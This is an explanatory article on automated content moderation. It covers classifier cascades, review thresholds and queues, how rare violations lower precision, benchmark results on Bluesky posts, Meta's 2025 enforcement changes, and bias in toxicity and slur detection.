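*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early cascade that Google used to review image adverts for sexual content. A filter selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on an older model. Software then removed duplicates, inactive adverts and images that already had labels, and chose a varied sample of the rest. This left a large model with fewer than 400,000 images to review, out of 400 million from 30 days.

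The system then copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of adverts it labelled as violating. Those labels also helped it select images for the next round. The system found roughly twice as many violations as the older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image adverts that violated this policy.

Copying verdicts saves more work on adverts than on personal videos, because advertisers reuse images. It also copies mistakes, so one wrong verdict can block a whole group of adverts. The results cover a single policy, and doubling the old model's recall doesn't show how many violations were still missed.

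### Live video and chat

A livestream has to be checked as it airs, and a slow decision lets viewers see the violation. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system that divides each stream into 20-second clips and checks every clip in two ways at the same time. A classifier looks for known kinds of violation, largely copyrighted sport, television and films. A similarity search compares the clip with past violations. The classifier takes about 0.4 seconds per clip and the search about 4 seconds.

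Unlike in a cascade, a violation escapes parallel checks only if both miss it. If two checks catch 90% and 80% of violations and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%. In practice, two checks often miss the same difficult items, so their combined recall is lower. The platform also has to pay to run both checks on every clip and deal with the false positives from both.

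Yew and colleagues found a large multimodal model too expensive to run on live traffic, so they trained a small model to reproduce its outputs, a method called distillation. The small classifier's average precision rose from 71% to 76%, compared with 80% for the large model. In long-running tests, the classifier cut views of unwanted livestreams by about 4%, and the similarity search cut them by a further 2% to 4%.

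OpenAI faces similar time pressure in chats. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers with high recall that pick out content about topics such as biology or self-harm. A reasoning model then applies the detailed policy to that content. It sometimes runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and the system can still intervene if it finds a problem. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some product launches.

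### From score to action

The platform usually compares the last model's score with two thresholds to decide whether to act automatically, ask a person or do nothing, as with the hate-speech classifiers that Kayyali describes. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) says that the company uses automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, and sends uncertain cases to moderators. A video that passes may be reviewed again if it attracts many views.

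The livestream classifier shows how thresholds divide the work.

| Precision | Recall |
|---|---|
| 70% | 75.6% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 85% | 62.9% |
| 90% | 47.4% |

TikTok tunes automated action to 90% precision, and moderators check detections in the 70% to 85% bands. For every 1,000 violating clips, the threshold for 90% precision flags about 526 clips, 474 of them violating. The threshold for 70% precision flags about 1,080, 756 of them violating. If people reviewed everything between the two thresholds, they would see about 554 clips, roughly half of which would not violate the rules. These numbers depend on how common violations are, because the same threshold produces more false alarms when violations are rarer.

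Human review soon becomes the main cost when a model passes uncertain cases to people. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) priced a system that sends a text to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 0.9. The system cost $31 per 1,000 texts if each human judgment cost 5 cents and $625 if each cost a dollar, compared with under 3 cents for the model alone. Those prices imply that people handled about 620 of every 1,000 texts and the model decided the rest.

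The best signal for choosing which items people review depends on the aim. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a low-cost model on 142,658 online comments. The model's confidence was the better guide for reducing the cost of errors and reviews. A different measure, how much its results varied when the judgment was broken into parts, was better at finding comments on which human raters disagreed. A platform that wants people to discuss contested cases may therefore need a different queue from one that only wants fewer expensive mistakes.

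Large models can also shorten the review queue. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it uses LLMs to take items out of the queue when they are very likely to be harmless. Meta also sometimes required several layers of review before removing a post. Requiring the layers to agree raises precision but lowers recall, as a cascade does.

### Which post a reviewer sees first

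*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's system sorted review jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers could take jobs only from queues that matched their skills. Small changes in workload can cause long delays. In one simulation, moving a queue to a different office raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22.

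When reviewers can't keep up, the order of the queue affects how many people see violating posts. Meta ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violating. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compares three ranking rules that platforms use. The first ranks posts by the probability of a violation, the second multiplies that probability by recent views, and the third multiplies it by predicted future views. In this invented example, each rule puts a different post first.

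| Post | Probability of violation | Views in the last hour | Predicted future views | Probability × recent views | Probability × future views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 90 | 450 |
| B | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| C | 0.2 | 300 | 20,000 | 60 | 4,000 |

The predicted views for post C may be misleading. Suppose the post has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 400,000 more views and will otherwise get none. The average is 20,000, but reviewing it now would probably be wasted effort. The platform could wait and move the post up the queue if it starts to spread.

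Gocmen and colleagues therefore propose this priority score:

priority = p × (V + E[min(γ, F)])

Here p is the probability of a violation, V is the number of recent views, F is the number of future views, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The cap γ limits how much a small chance of enormous reach can raise a post's priority. With a cap of 5,000, post C's capped average is 250 views and its priority is 0.2 × (300 + 250) = 110. If the predictions for the other two posts are certain, B scores 1,500 and A scores 540, so C is reviewed last.

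In simulations using real YouTube view counts and invented violation probabilities, this rule reduced violating views by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules. It could also prevent as many violating views as those rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Gocmen and colleagues haven't shown that the gains would be as large on a live platform.

Counting views also gives little weight to harm that few people see. A threat sent to one person may be more dangerous than a crude joke with a million views. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure that partly corrects for this by scoring each post as (predicted future views + constant) × severity. The constant gives a severe post some priority even if nobody else is likely to see it.

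## Why rare violations make false alarms common

A detector that rarely flags harmless posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Harmless posts far outnumber violating ones, so even a small error rate on harmless posts produces many false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on prevalence (π), recall (r) and the false positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Out of N posts, Nπ are violating, and the detector flags Nπr of them. It also flags N(1 − π)f of the harmless ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

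precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

If a detector with 67% recall and 55% precision reviews a million posts, 2.7% of them violating, it catches about 18,090 of the 27,000 violating posts. Majumdar and colleagues measured roughly these rates for the best model in their test on Bluesky posts. Since the posts it catches make up 55% of its flags, the detector flags about 32,890 posts in all, and about 14,800 of them are false alarms. These false alarms are only 1.5% of the 973,000 harmless posts (the false positive rate), but they are nearly half of the detector's flags.

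The table shows the same detector's results for a million posts at other levels of prevalence. The last row uses the share of user prompts in which OpenAI found hateful threats.

| Prevalence | Violating posts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 270,000 | 180,900 | 11,100 | 94% |
| 2.7% | 27,000 | 18,090 | 14,800 | 55% |
| 0.27% | 2,700 | 1,809 | 15,200 | 11% |
| 0.017% | 170 | 114 | 15,200 | 0.7% |

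Correct flags fall by nine-tenths from the second row to the third, but false alarms hardly change because nearly all the posts were already harmless.

Rearranging the formula gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

correct flags / false alarms = (violating posts / harmless posts) × (r / f)

This detector is about 44 times as likely to flag a violating post as a harmless one. At 2.7% prevalence, there are 36 harmless posts for every violating one, so the detector makes 44/36, or about 1.2, correct flags per false alarm. At 0.27%, there are 369 harmless posts per violating one, and the detector makes only 0.12 correct flags per false alarm. To get back to 55% precision with the same recall, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.15%, a tenth of what it was.

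Single categories of violation are often this rare. Bickert (2022) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* that bullying and harassment accounted for eight to nine of every 10,000 views on Facebook. That figure understates how much bullying people upload, because it counts views rather than posts, and a post that Meta removes before anyone sees it has no views.

### ModerationBench

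The 55% and 67% come from ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 labelled Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. It has four parts of 1,000 posts each:

- random posts from March to December 2025
- posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine harm labels
- look-alikes, which are unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones
- posts by verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies, where violations should be very rare

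The researchers found the look-alikes by running a similarity search on 40 million posts. For each post that Bluesky had labelled, they took the most similar unlabelled post.

Two of the researchers judged every post separately, without seeing replies or linked pages, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They counted a post as violating if it should carry one of Bluesky's labels. Many such posts may stay up, since Bluesky allows labelled adult content. They judged 2.7% of the random posts violating, 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, 34.6% of the look-alikes and none of the organisations' posts.

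The table gives precision and then recall for each system. Except where it says otherwise, the models received Bluesky's policy.

| System | Random posts | Labelled by Bluesky | Look-alikes | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% / 67% | 88% / 97% | 80% / 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 31% / 58% | 87% / 98% | 72% / 86% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% / 67% | 87% / 97% | 75% / 88% | 0% |
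| Qwen3.5 | 44% / 62% | 88% / 96% | 72% / 84% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 30% / 83% | 87% / 96% | 65% / 93% | 2.0% |
| Mistral | 22% / 88% | 86% / 96% | 61% / 95% | 1.6% |
| Shieldstral, a guard model built on Mistral | 7% / 96% | 85% / 97% | 51% / 96% | 7.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% / 50% | 92% / 61% | 66% / 52% | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own policy | 9% / 42% | 93% / 53% | 61% / 47% | 15.3% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% / 12% | 83% / 100% | none flagged | 0% |

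The researchers chose one group of posts that Bluesky's system had flagged and another that it had not, which determined Bluesky's results in the third and fourth columns. The 34.6% therefore does not estimate how much violating content Bluesky misses overall. However, searching for neighbours of known violations found missed violations about 13 times as often as random sampling found violations of any kind.

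Every model has its lowest precision on the random posts, as the formula predicts. The groups also differ in how hard their harmless posts are to classify. Calculations from the published rates show that Gemini flagged about 1.3% of the harmless random posts, about 11% of the harmless look-alikes and roughly two-thirds of the posts that Bluesky had labelled but the annotators judged harmless. Yet its precision was highest in this last group, because 84% of the posts there were violations. Its 88% precision was only four percentage points higher than it would have been if it had flagged every post in the group.

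### How far to trust the scores

The random posts are the only part of ModerationBench that resembles real traffic, and the annotators found only 27 violations among them. The published scores are consistent with a slightly smaller pool of 988 posts with 24 violations, of which Gemini caught 16 while raising 13 false alarms. Because these counts are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 47% to 82% for Gemini's recall and 38% to 72% for its precision. Gemma 4 also caught 16 violations, and its precision was lower because it raised nine more false alarms. That difference is weak evidence for preferring Gemini.

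The labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, the two annotators disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number of violations they eventually agreed on.

Bluesky's score is less certain still, because two of the study's tables give different figures for the share of random posts that its system flagged, 0.6% and 0.3%. Only the lower figure fits the reported recall of 12%, which corresponds to three of 24 violations. The higher figure corresponds to six posts, and Singh and colleagues also found that Bluesky had labelled six of 27 violations. Six correct flags would give 22% recall and an F1 of 0.36 instead of the published 0.22. Majumdar and colleagues report that the best model nearly tripled Bluesky's F1, with 0.60 against 0.22, but the improvement would be only about two-thirds if Bluesky's F1 were 0.36.

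The main finding still holds after this correction. Even with six catches, the confidence interval for Bluesky's recall ends at about 41%, below Gemini's entire interval. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the two tested, so a new test would probably show a wider gap. But violations would be just as rare, so to be useful for the rarest ones, stronger models would need to raise far fewer false alarms as well as catch more.

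### Fewer flags from fuller rules

A longer policy can reduce false alarms without any change to the model. Majumdar and colleagues first gave models only short definitions of Bluesky's labels, 242 words in all. They then added the community guidelines (1,574 words), detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words), or both. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers had a language model draft many of the details from the documentation of Hive, Bluesky's image-classifier vendor.

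Given only definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. They reduced flagging in every model, while the guidelines reduced it in most. The extra text slowed review modestly, from about 61 posts a minute to 49 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under every version of the prompt for 95% of posts, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%, so the gain came from a small number of borderline posts. When violations are rare, changing 1% or 2% of verdicts can determine whether most flags are right.

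Examples of past decisions can replace detailed rules, but they led some models to flag more posts. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 ten typical examples of each label, its recall on random posts rose from 67% to 92%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. It caught six more violations and raised about 26 more false alarms. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review did worse, with an average false positive rate of 28.7% over ten models, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Across all the example-based tests, 43% of false alarms were harmless posts that a model had labeled rude, so a platform could avoid many false alarms by leaving that label to human reviewers.

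### When the test set is mostly violations

Test sets often contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic, because a random sample would contain too few to measure recall. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, used 1,500 items from a system that screens content for AI models, of which 934 (62%) were risky and 566 were benign. They compared ways of adding lessons from past cases to a model's prompt. One method used the same short summary for every item, while another searched a library for the ten lessons most relevant to each item.

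The search did much better on the main measure, putting 82.1% of items in exactly the right category, compared with 69.4% for the summary. It also wrongly flagged more of the benign items, 7.1% compared with 5.2%. This looks like an excellent trade on the test set. Based on the published rates, the search recognised about 108 more risky items, counting only those it placed in the right broad category, and added about 11 false alarms.

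In a pool like Bluesky's, where about 2.7% of items are risky, the same rates would catch about 3,100 more risky items per million but raise 18,500 more false alarms. That is about six extra false alarms for each extra catch, whereas on the test set there were ten extra catches for each extra false alarm. The search method's precision drops from about 95% on the test set to about 26%, and it would be about 3% if only 0.27% of items were risky.

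The prevalence in the live system may be quite different from Bluesky's. Sun and Zhang note that their mix doesn't match live traffic, and they use accuracy only to compare methods, not to predict performance. But even a comparison can mislead. At 2.7% prevalence, the short summary would have higher precision than the other method, despite its lower accuracy, so a company with few reviewers might reasonably choose it.

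Even a perfect result on a small set of harmless items can't show that a detector is good enough for rare violations. A detector that flagged none of the 566 benign items could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 0.5%, by a standard statistical rule. At 0.27% prevalence and 67% recall, that rate would mean a precision of about 25%. Using easy items can also hide false positives. In ModerationBench, Gemini flagged none of the organisations' 1,000 posts, but it flagged 13 harmless posts in the random sample, where ordinary people swear, joke and argue.

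### Curves for rare events

Engineers often judge a detector by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect detector reaches the top left corner, with full recall and no false positives. Prevalence doesn't affect the curve, because recall is calculated only from violating items and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. This makes it easier to compare detectors tested on content with different shares of violations, but the curve doesn't show how much work false alarms will create.

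Only 30% of the random posts that Llama 4 flagged were violations, even though its recall was 83% and its false positive rate was about 5%. Those rates put it close to the ideal corner of an ROC chart. Halving the false positive rate would raise precision to about 47%, but would move the point on the chart by only 2.4 percentage points, which is barely visible.

A precision-recall curve shows such differences. It plots precision against recall, and neither measure counts the harmless posts that the detector correctly ignored, so their huge number can't inflate the result. A platform can use the curve to see how many false alarms its reviewers would face at each level of recall.

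A precision-recall curve applies only to pools with about the same prevalence as the test set. Random guessing gives an area under the curve about equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.6 would be impressive for violations that make up one post in 1,000 but no better than guessing on Sun and Zhang's test set. A buyer who doesn't know the test set's prevalence can't tell whether the area is impressive. If the vendor publishes recall and the false positive rate at a given threshold, the buyer can put its own prevalence into the formula and estimate precision.

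### The threshold as a choice between harms

No curve shows which point on it to choose, since that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post is violating, a the harm of removing a harmless post, and b the harm of leaving a violating one up. Removing the post does an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and leaving it up does an expected harm of pb. Removal is the less harmful choice when

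p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should remove any post that is more likely than not to violate its rules. A threshold of 0.9 implies that wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving one up. That might be reasonable for a rude joke, but hardly for instructions on how to join a terrorist attack. This reasoning also requires scores that are calibrated for the platform's own traffic.

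The right threshold can also differ between audiences. In 2025, Meta decided to act less on milder violations, but said it would keep hiding content such as bullying from teenagers before anyone reported it. It had judged that a missed insult does more harm to a 14-year-old than to an adult.

A platform can also avoid part of the choice by running the detector only on posts that users have reported, where prevalence is much higher. If one in five of those posts were violating, the detector from the worked example would have a precision of about 92% instead of 55%. The true figure would be lower, because harmless posts that people report tend to resemble violations. The platform would also miss violations that nobody reports.

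### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta made both changes in January 2025. According to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), it focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and waited for user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also required much more confidence before removing content in general. Meta lists these steps as a response to the risk that its enforcement limits freedom of expression.

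Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It then raised thresholds and switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

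Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

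Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that people produced in the third quarter of 2025. This describes the same errors as "one removal in ten", but as a share of all content instead of a share of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of content in total, so this share would have been under 1% even if every removal had been a mistake. People produced hundreds of billions of items, so even a small share can be a large number; 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

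#### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

A company can reduce its mistaken removals by judging content more accurately or by removing less of it. If it makes ten million removals with 85% precision, 1.5 million are mistakes. Cutting removals to five million at the same precision halves the mistakes. The trade publication Social Media Today raised this objection to Meta's claims, pointing to a steep fall in its action against bullying and harassment. Meta's own *False Positive Volume* (2025) lists the amount of enforcement among the reasons the number of false positives changes.

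Both explanations probably apply. Meta's precision seems to have risen from between 80% and 90% to just over 90%, although the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks and the later ones may not. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, it fell by 40%. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta would also have had to remove far fewer posts, unless precision improved more in the United States than elsewhere.

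The overall figure is a poor guide to accuracy under any one policy because it mostly reflects the content Meta removes most often. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. Suppose 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 60% of eight million removals for violence were. Overall precision would still be 91%. Someone whose angry political post was removed for violence would have faced a much higher risk of error than the overall error rate of 9%.

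Precision doesn't measure missed violations either. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel samples of content it has already acted on. Calculating recall would require the total number of violations people uploaded, which Meta doesn't report in these figures. The closest measure it publishes is prevalence, which is counted in views.

#### What happened to prevalence

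Meta reported stable prevalence for most kinds of violation after the change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the clearest exception.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher, no figure given | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
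| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected the labels |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes part of the early rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so the trade-off occurs in practice. It is impossible to tell how much of the total rise those efforts explain, because the way reviewers labelled the samples changed partway through the series. Later figures may not be comparable either, because Meta said in March 2026 that it would also use AI to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports.

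Bullying on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed this to a burst of sharing in March 2025. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, after Meta used LLMs to find content that its earlier systems had missed. Overall precision did not fall in that period. Unlike a higher threshold, a better detector can reduce both false alarms and missed violations.

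Hate speech is harder to assess because Meta changed its policy along with its thresholds. In January 2025 it began to allow more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. Newly permitted posts no longer count towards prevalence, however many people see them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That finding is consistent with stable prevalence if many of those comments now comply with Meta's rules.

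## When the same words break the rules in one setting and not in another

A forbidden comment can become acceptable when the policy or the setting changes, even if its wording stays the same. "See you outside school at three" is an ordinary message from a father to his daughter, but it may be a threat if a court has ordered him to stay away from her.

Context here means facts outside the item that change the right decision, such as who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose, and what came earlier in the conversation. The reply "Yes, all of them" is harmless after "Have the kittens found homes?" and hateful after "Should we drive those people out of town?" A system that receives only the reply can't distinguish the two cases.

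### Six uses of one slur

For example, a policy may forbid slurs as attacks but allow them in other uses. Suppose "mudfoot" is a slur for people from an imaginary marshland. Each post in the table contains the word, and the last column gives a fact that could reverse the decision a reviewer would probably make from the text alone.

| Use | Post | Likely decision | Fact that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
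| Attack | "Get off our bus, mudfoot." | Remove | Two friends from the marshes are teasing each other |
| Mention (discussing the word itself) | "'Mudfoot' is a short word that really stings." | Keep | The post answers a request for insults to shout at a family |
| Quotation | "The landlord said, 'No mudfoots.'" | Keep | The poster is advertising the flat on the landlord's behalf |
| Reclamation (members of the group using the word with pride or affection) | "Mudfoot and proud! See you at the parade." | Keep | An outsider is mocking the parade |
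| Counter-speech (answering hateful speech) | "Stop calling my neighbours mudfoots." | Keep | Nobody had, and the poster repeats the line daily to taunt them |
| Satire | "Rain again. Mudfoots to blame, says man with no umbrella." | Keep | The account regularly blames marsh people in earnest |

Wording often shows that a writer is quoting someone or objecting to what was said, and a good language model can detect those cues. Reclaimed use of a slur is harder to recognise because a member of the group and an outsider can write exactly the same sentence.

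Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether people judge a sentence harmful. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, made 109 templates by blanking out the slur, and filled the blanks with LGBTQ slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting sentences harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had.

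Part of that gap came from the definition the annotators received, which counted attacking or stereotyping a minority as harmful only when an outsider did it. Purpose mattered too, since the annotators were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to it.

### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

People who abuse a group often name it, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as evidence of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this shortcut in a model that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

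0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

With no other information, a model's best score for any comment containing "gay" would be about 0.58, six times the average. The real model could also use the surrounding words, but its training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay" for it to learn when the word was harmless. It gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate (FPR) with the rate for the whole set and added up the gaps:

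total gap = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They then retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen for using the worst-affected terms harmlessly. The total gap fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, and the model ranked ordinary comments about as well as before. These totals apparently add up the gaps from the ten copies of each model that they trained. Adding the same number of random passages raised the total slightly, to 77.72, so extra data alone didn't help. The method works only for terms that somebody has thought to list.

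Automated review can mistake dialect for toxic language. The classifier Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". It scored the second sentence at 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced such errors to the training labels. They examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

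Classifiers trained on those labels showed the same pattern. The first flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white users. The second flagged 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% for the English typical of white users. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94% against 88%, because nearly all those tweets were labeled "offensive" in the data. A company that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for Black users.

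Sap and colleagues also tested whether more context would change annotators' judgments, collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets from separate groups of workers. Without extra information, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, a company can evidently change what its classifier learns by changing what it shows annotators.

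### Commercial services in 2024

Vendors had years to correct these known biases. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows results on two of their four test sets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, many of which imply hatred without using slurs. HateXplain contains short posts written by people, and the abuse in them is more open.

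| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

The 33% figure for OpenAI may be a mistake, because the service's published accuracy on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54%. Either way, the services mostly missed hate that lacked the usual vocabulary and flagged many harmless posts in a collection full of that vocabulary. Thresholds were partly responsible, since Perspective ranked ToxiGen's statements fairly well and a lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful ones it missed.

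Hartmann and colleagues then changed only the group named in a sentence, for example by replacing a majority group with a minority. Most minority terms raised the scores of harmless sentences. LGBTQ terms had the strongest effect and raised scores on every service. Terms for Latino people, however, usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least biased.

They also read samples of the errors. Among OpenAI's false alarms, 15% were neutral sentences that merely named a group, 12% were descriptive statements, 10% were reclaimed language and 6% were counter-speech. The researchers thought another 10% really were hateful, and they couldn't decide on 13%, sometimes because they needed more context. The actual false positive rates were therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table. The audit shows how long a known bias survived in commercial products, but OpenAI replaced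 the tested model in September 2024, so the results don't measure how common the bias is now.

### The audit of reclaimed slurs

In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of how eight language models and Perspective handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur that they call the f-word, and the b-word, an insult aimed at women.

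Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 annotators, whom they recruited through the professional networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Annotators judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Assuming that the post's author belonged to that community, they decided whether the word expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. They also said whether they would want a model to report the post as hate speech if a member had written it, and if an outsider had.

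Chance and Chang combined the labels "pride" and "camaraderie" as "reclaimed", counted "neither" as "derogatory", and took the majority vote. By this measure, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed. Four of the eight models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and the small model WildLlama). The other four were OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Most of the models date from 2024, and far stronger ones are now available.

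None of the models agreed well with the majority vote. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some models did worse than chance. Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. The table shows the models' results alongside two findings from the earlier study. Agreement among annotators is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a scale similar to kappa's. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective's identity-attack score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

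| Slur | Annotators' agreement on "reclaimed" | Models' agreement with the majority | Perspective's gap, author a member | Perspective's gap, author an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | −0.03 | At or below chance, except Llama 3.1 (0.04) | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.10 | Low, and below chance for some | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Chance and Chang conclude that the models fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. This is hard to establish from the labels, because the annotators' agreement on the n-word was no better than chance. When annotators disagree that much, their majority vote is a poor standard, and even an excellent model could score near zero against it.

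Perspective's scores are better evidence of unequal treatment. For posts containing the n-word, its scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for non-Black authors than to what they wanted for Black authors. It gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40, and it scored one post that paraphrased a rap lyric much too highly.

#### Comparing unlike answers

Some of the moderation models couldn't directly classify posts as derogatory or not. Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe, and WildGuard assesses whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, so Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" and "harmful" as "derogatory". But a rude joke about a friend can be derogatory without violating a safety policy, and a post that uses a slur proudly can be unsafe because it also contains a threat. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and had the lowest accuracy, 37%. A platform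 shouldn't use it to review such posts, but the result doesn't show that WildGuard would classify them as derogatory if it had that option.

#### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang also tried a fuller prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose by up to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The test excluded Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard because their answers don't vary with the prompt.

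The written explanations changed more uniformly. Models given the short prompt had called some uses of the b-word affectionate or playful, but with the fuller prompt they repeated its words "identity", "pride" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs. The prompt's word "reclamatory" even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

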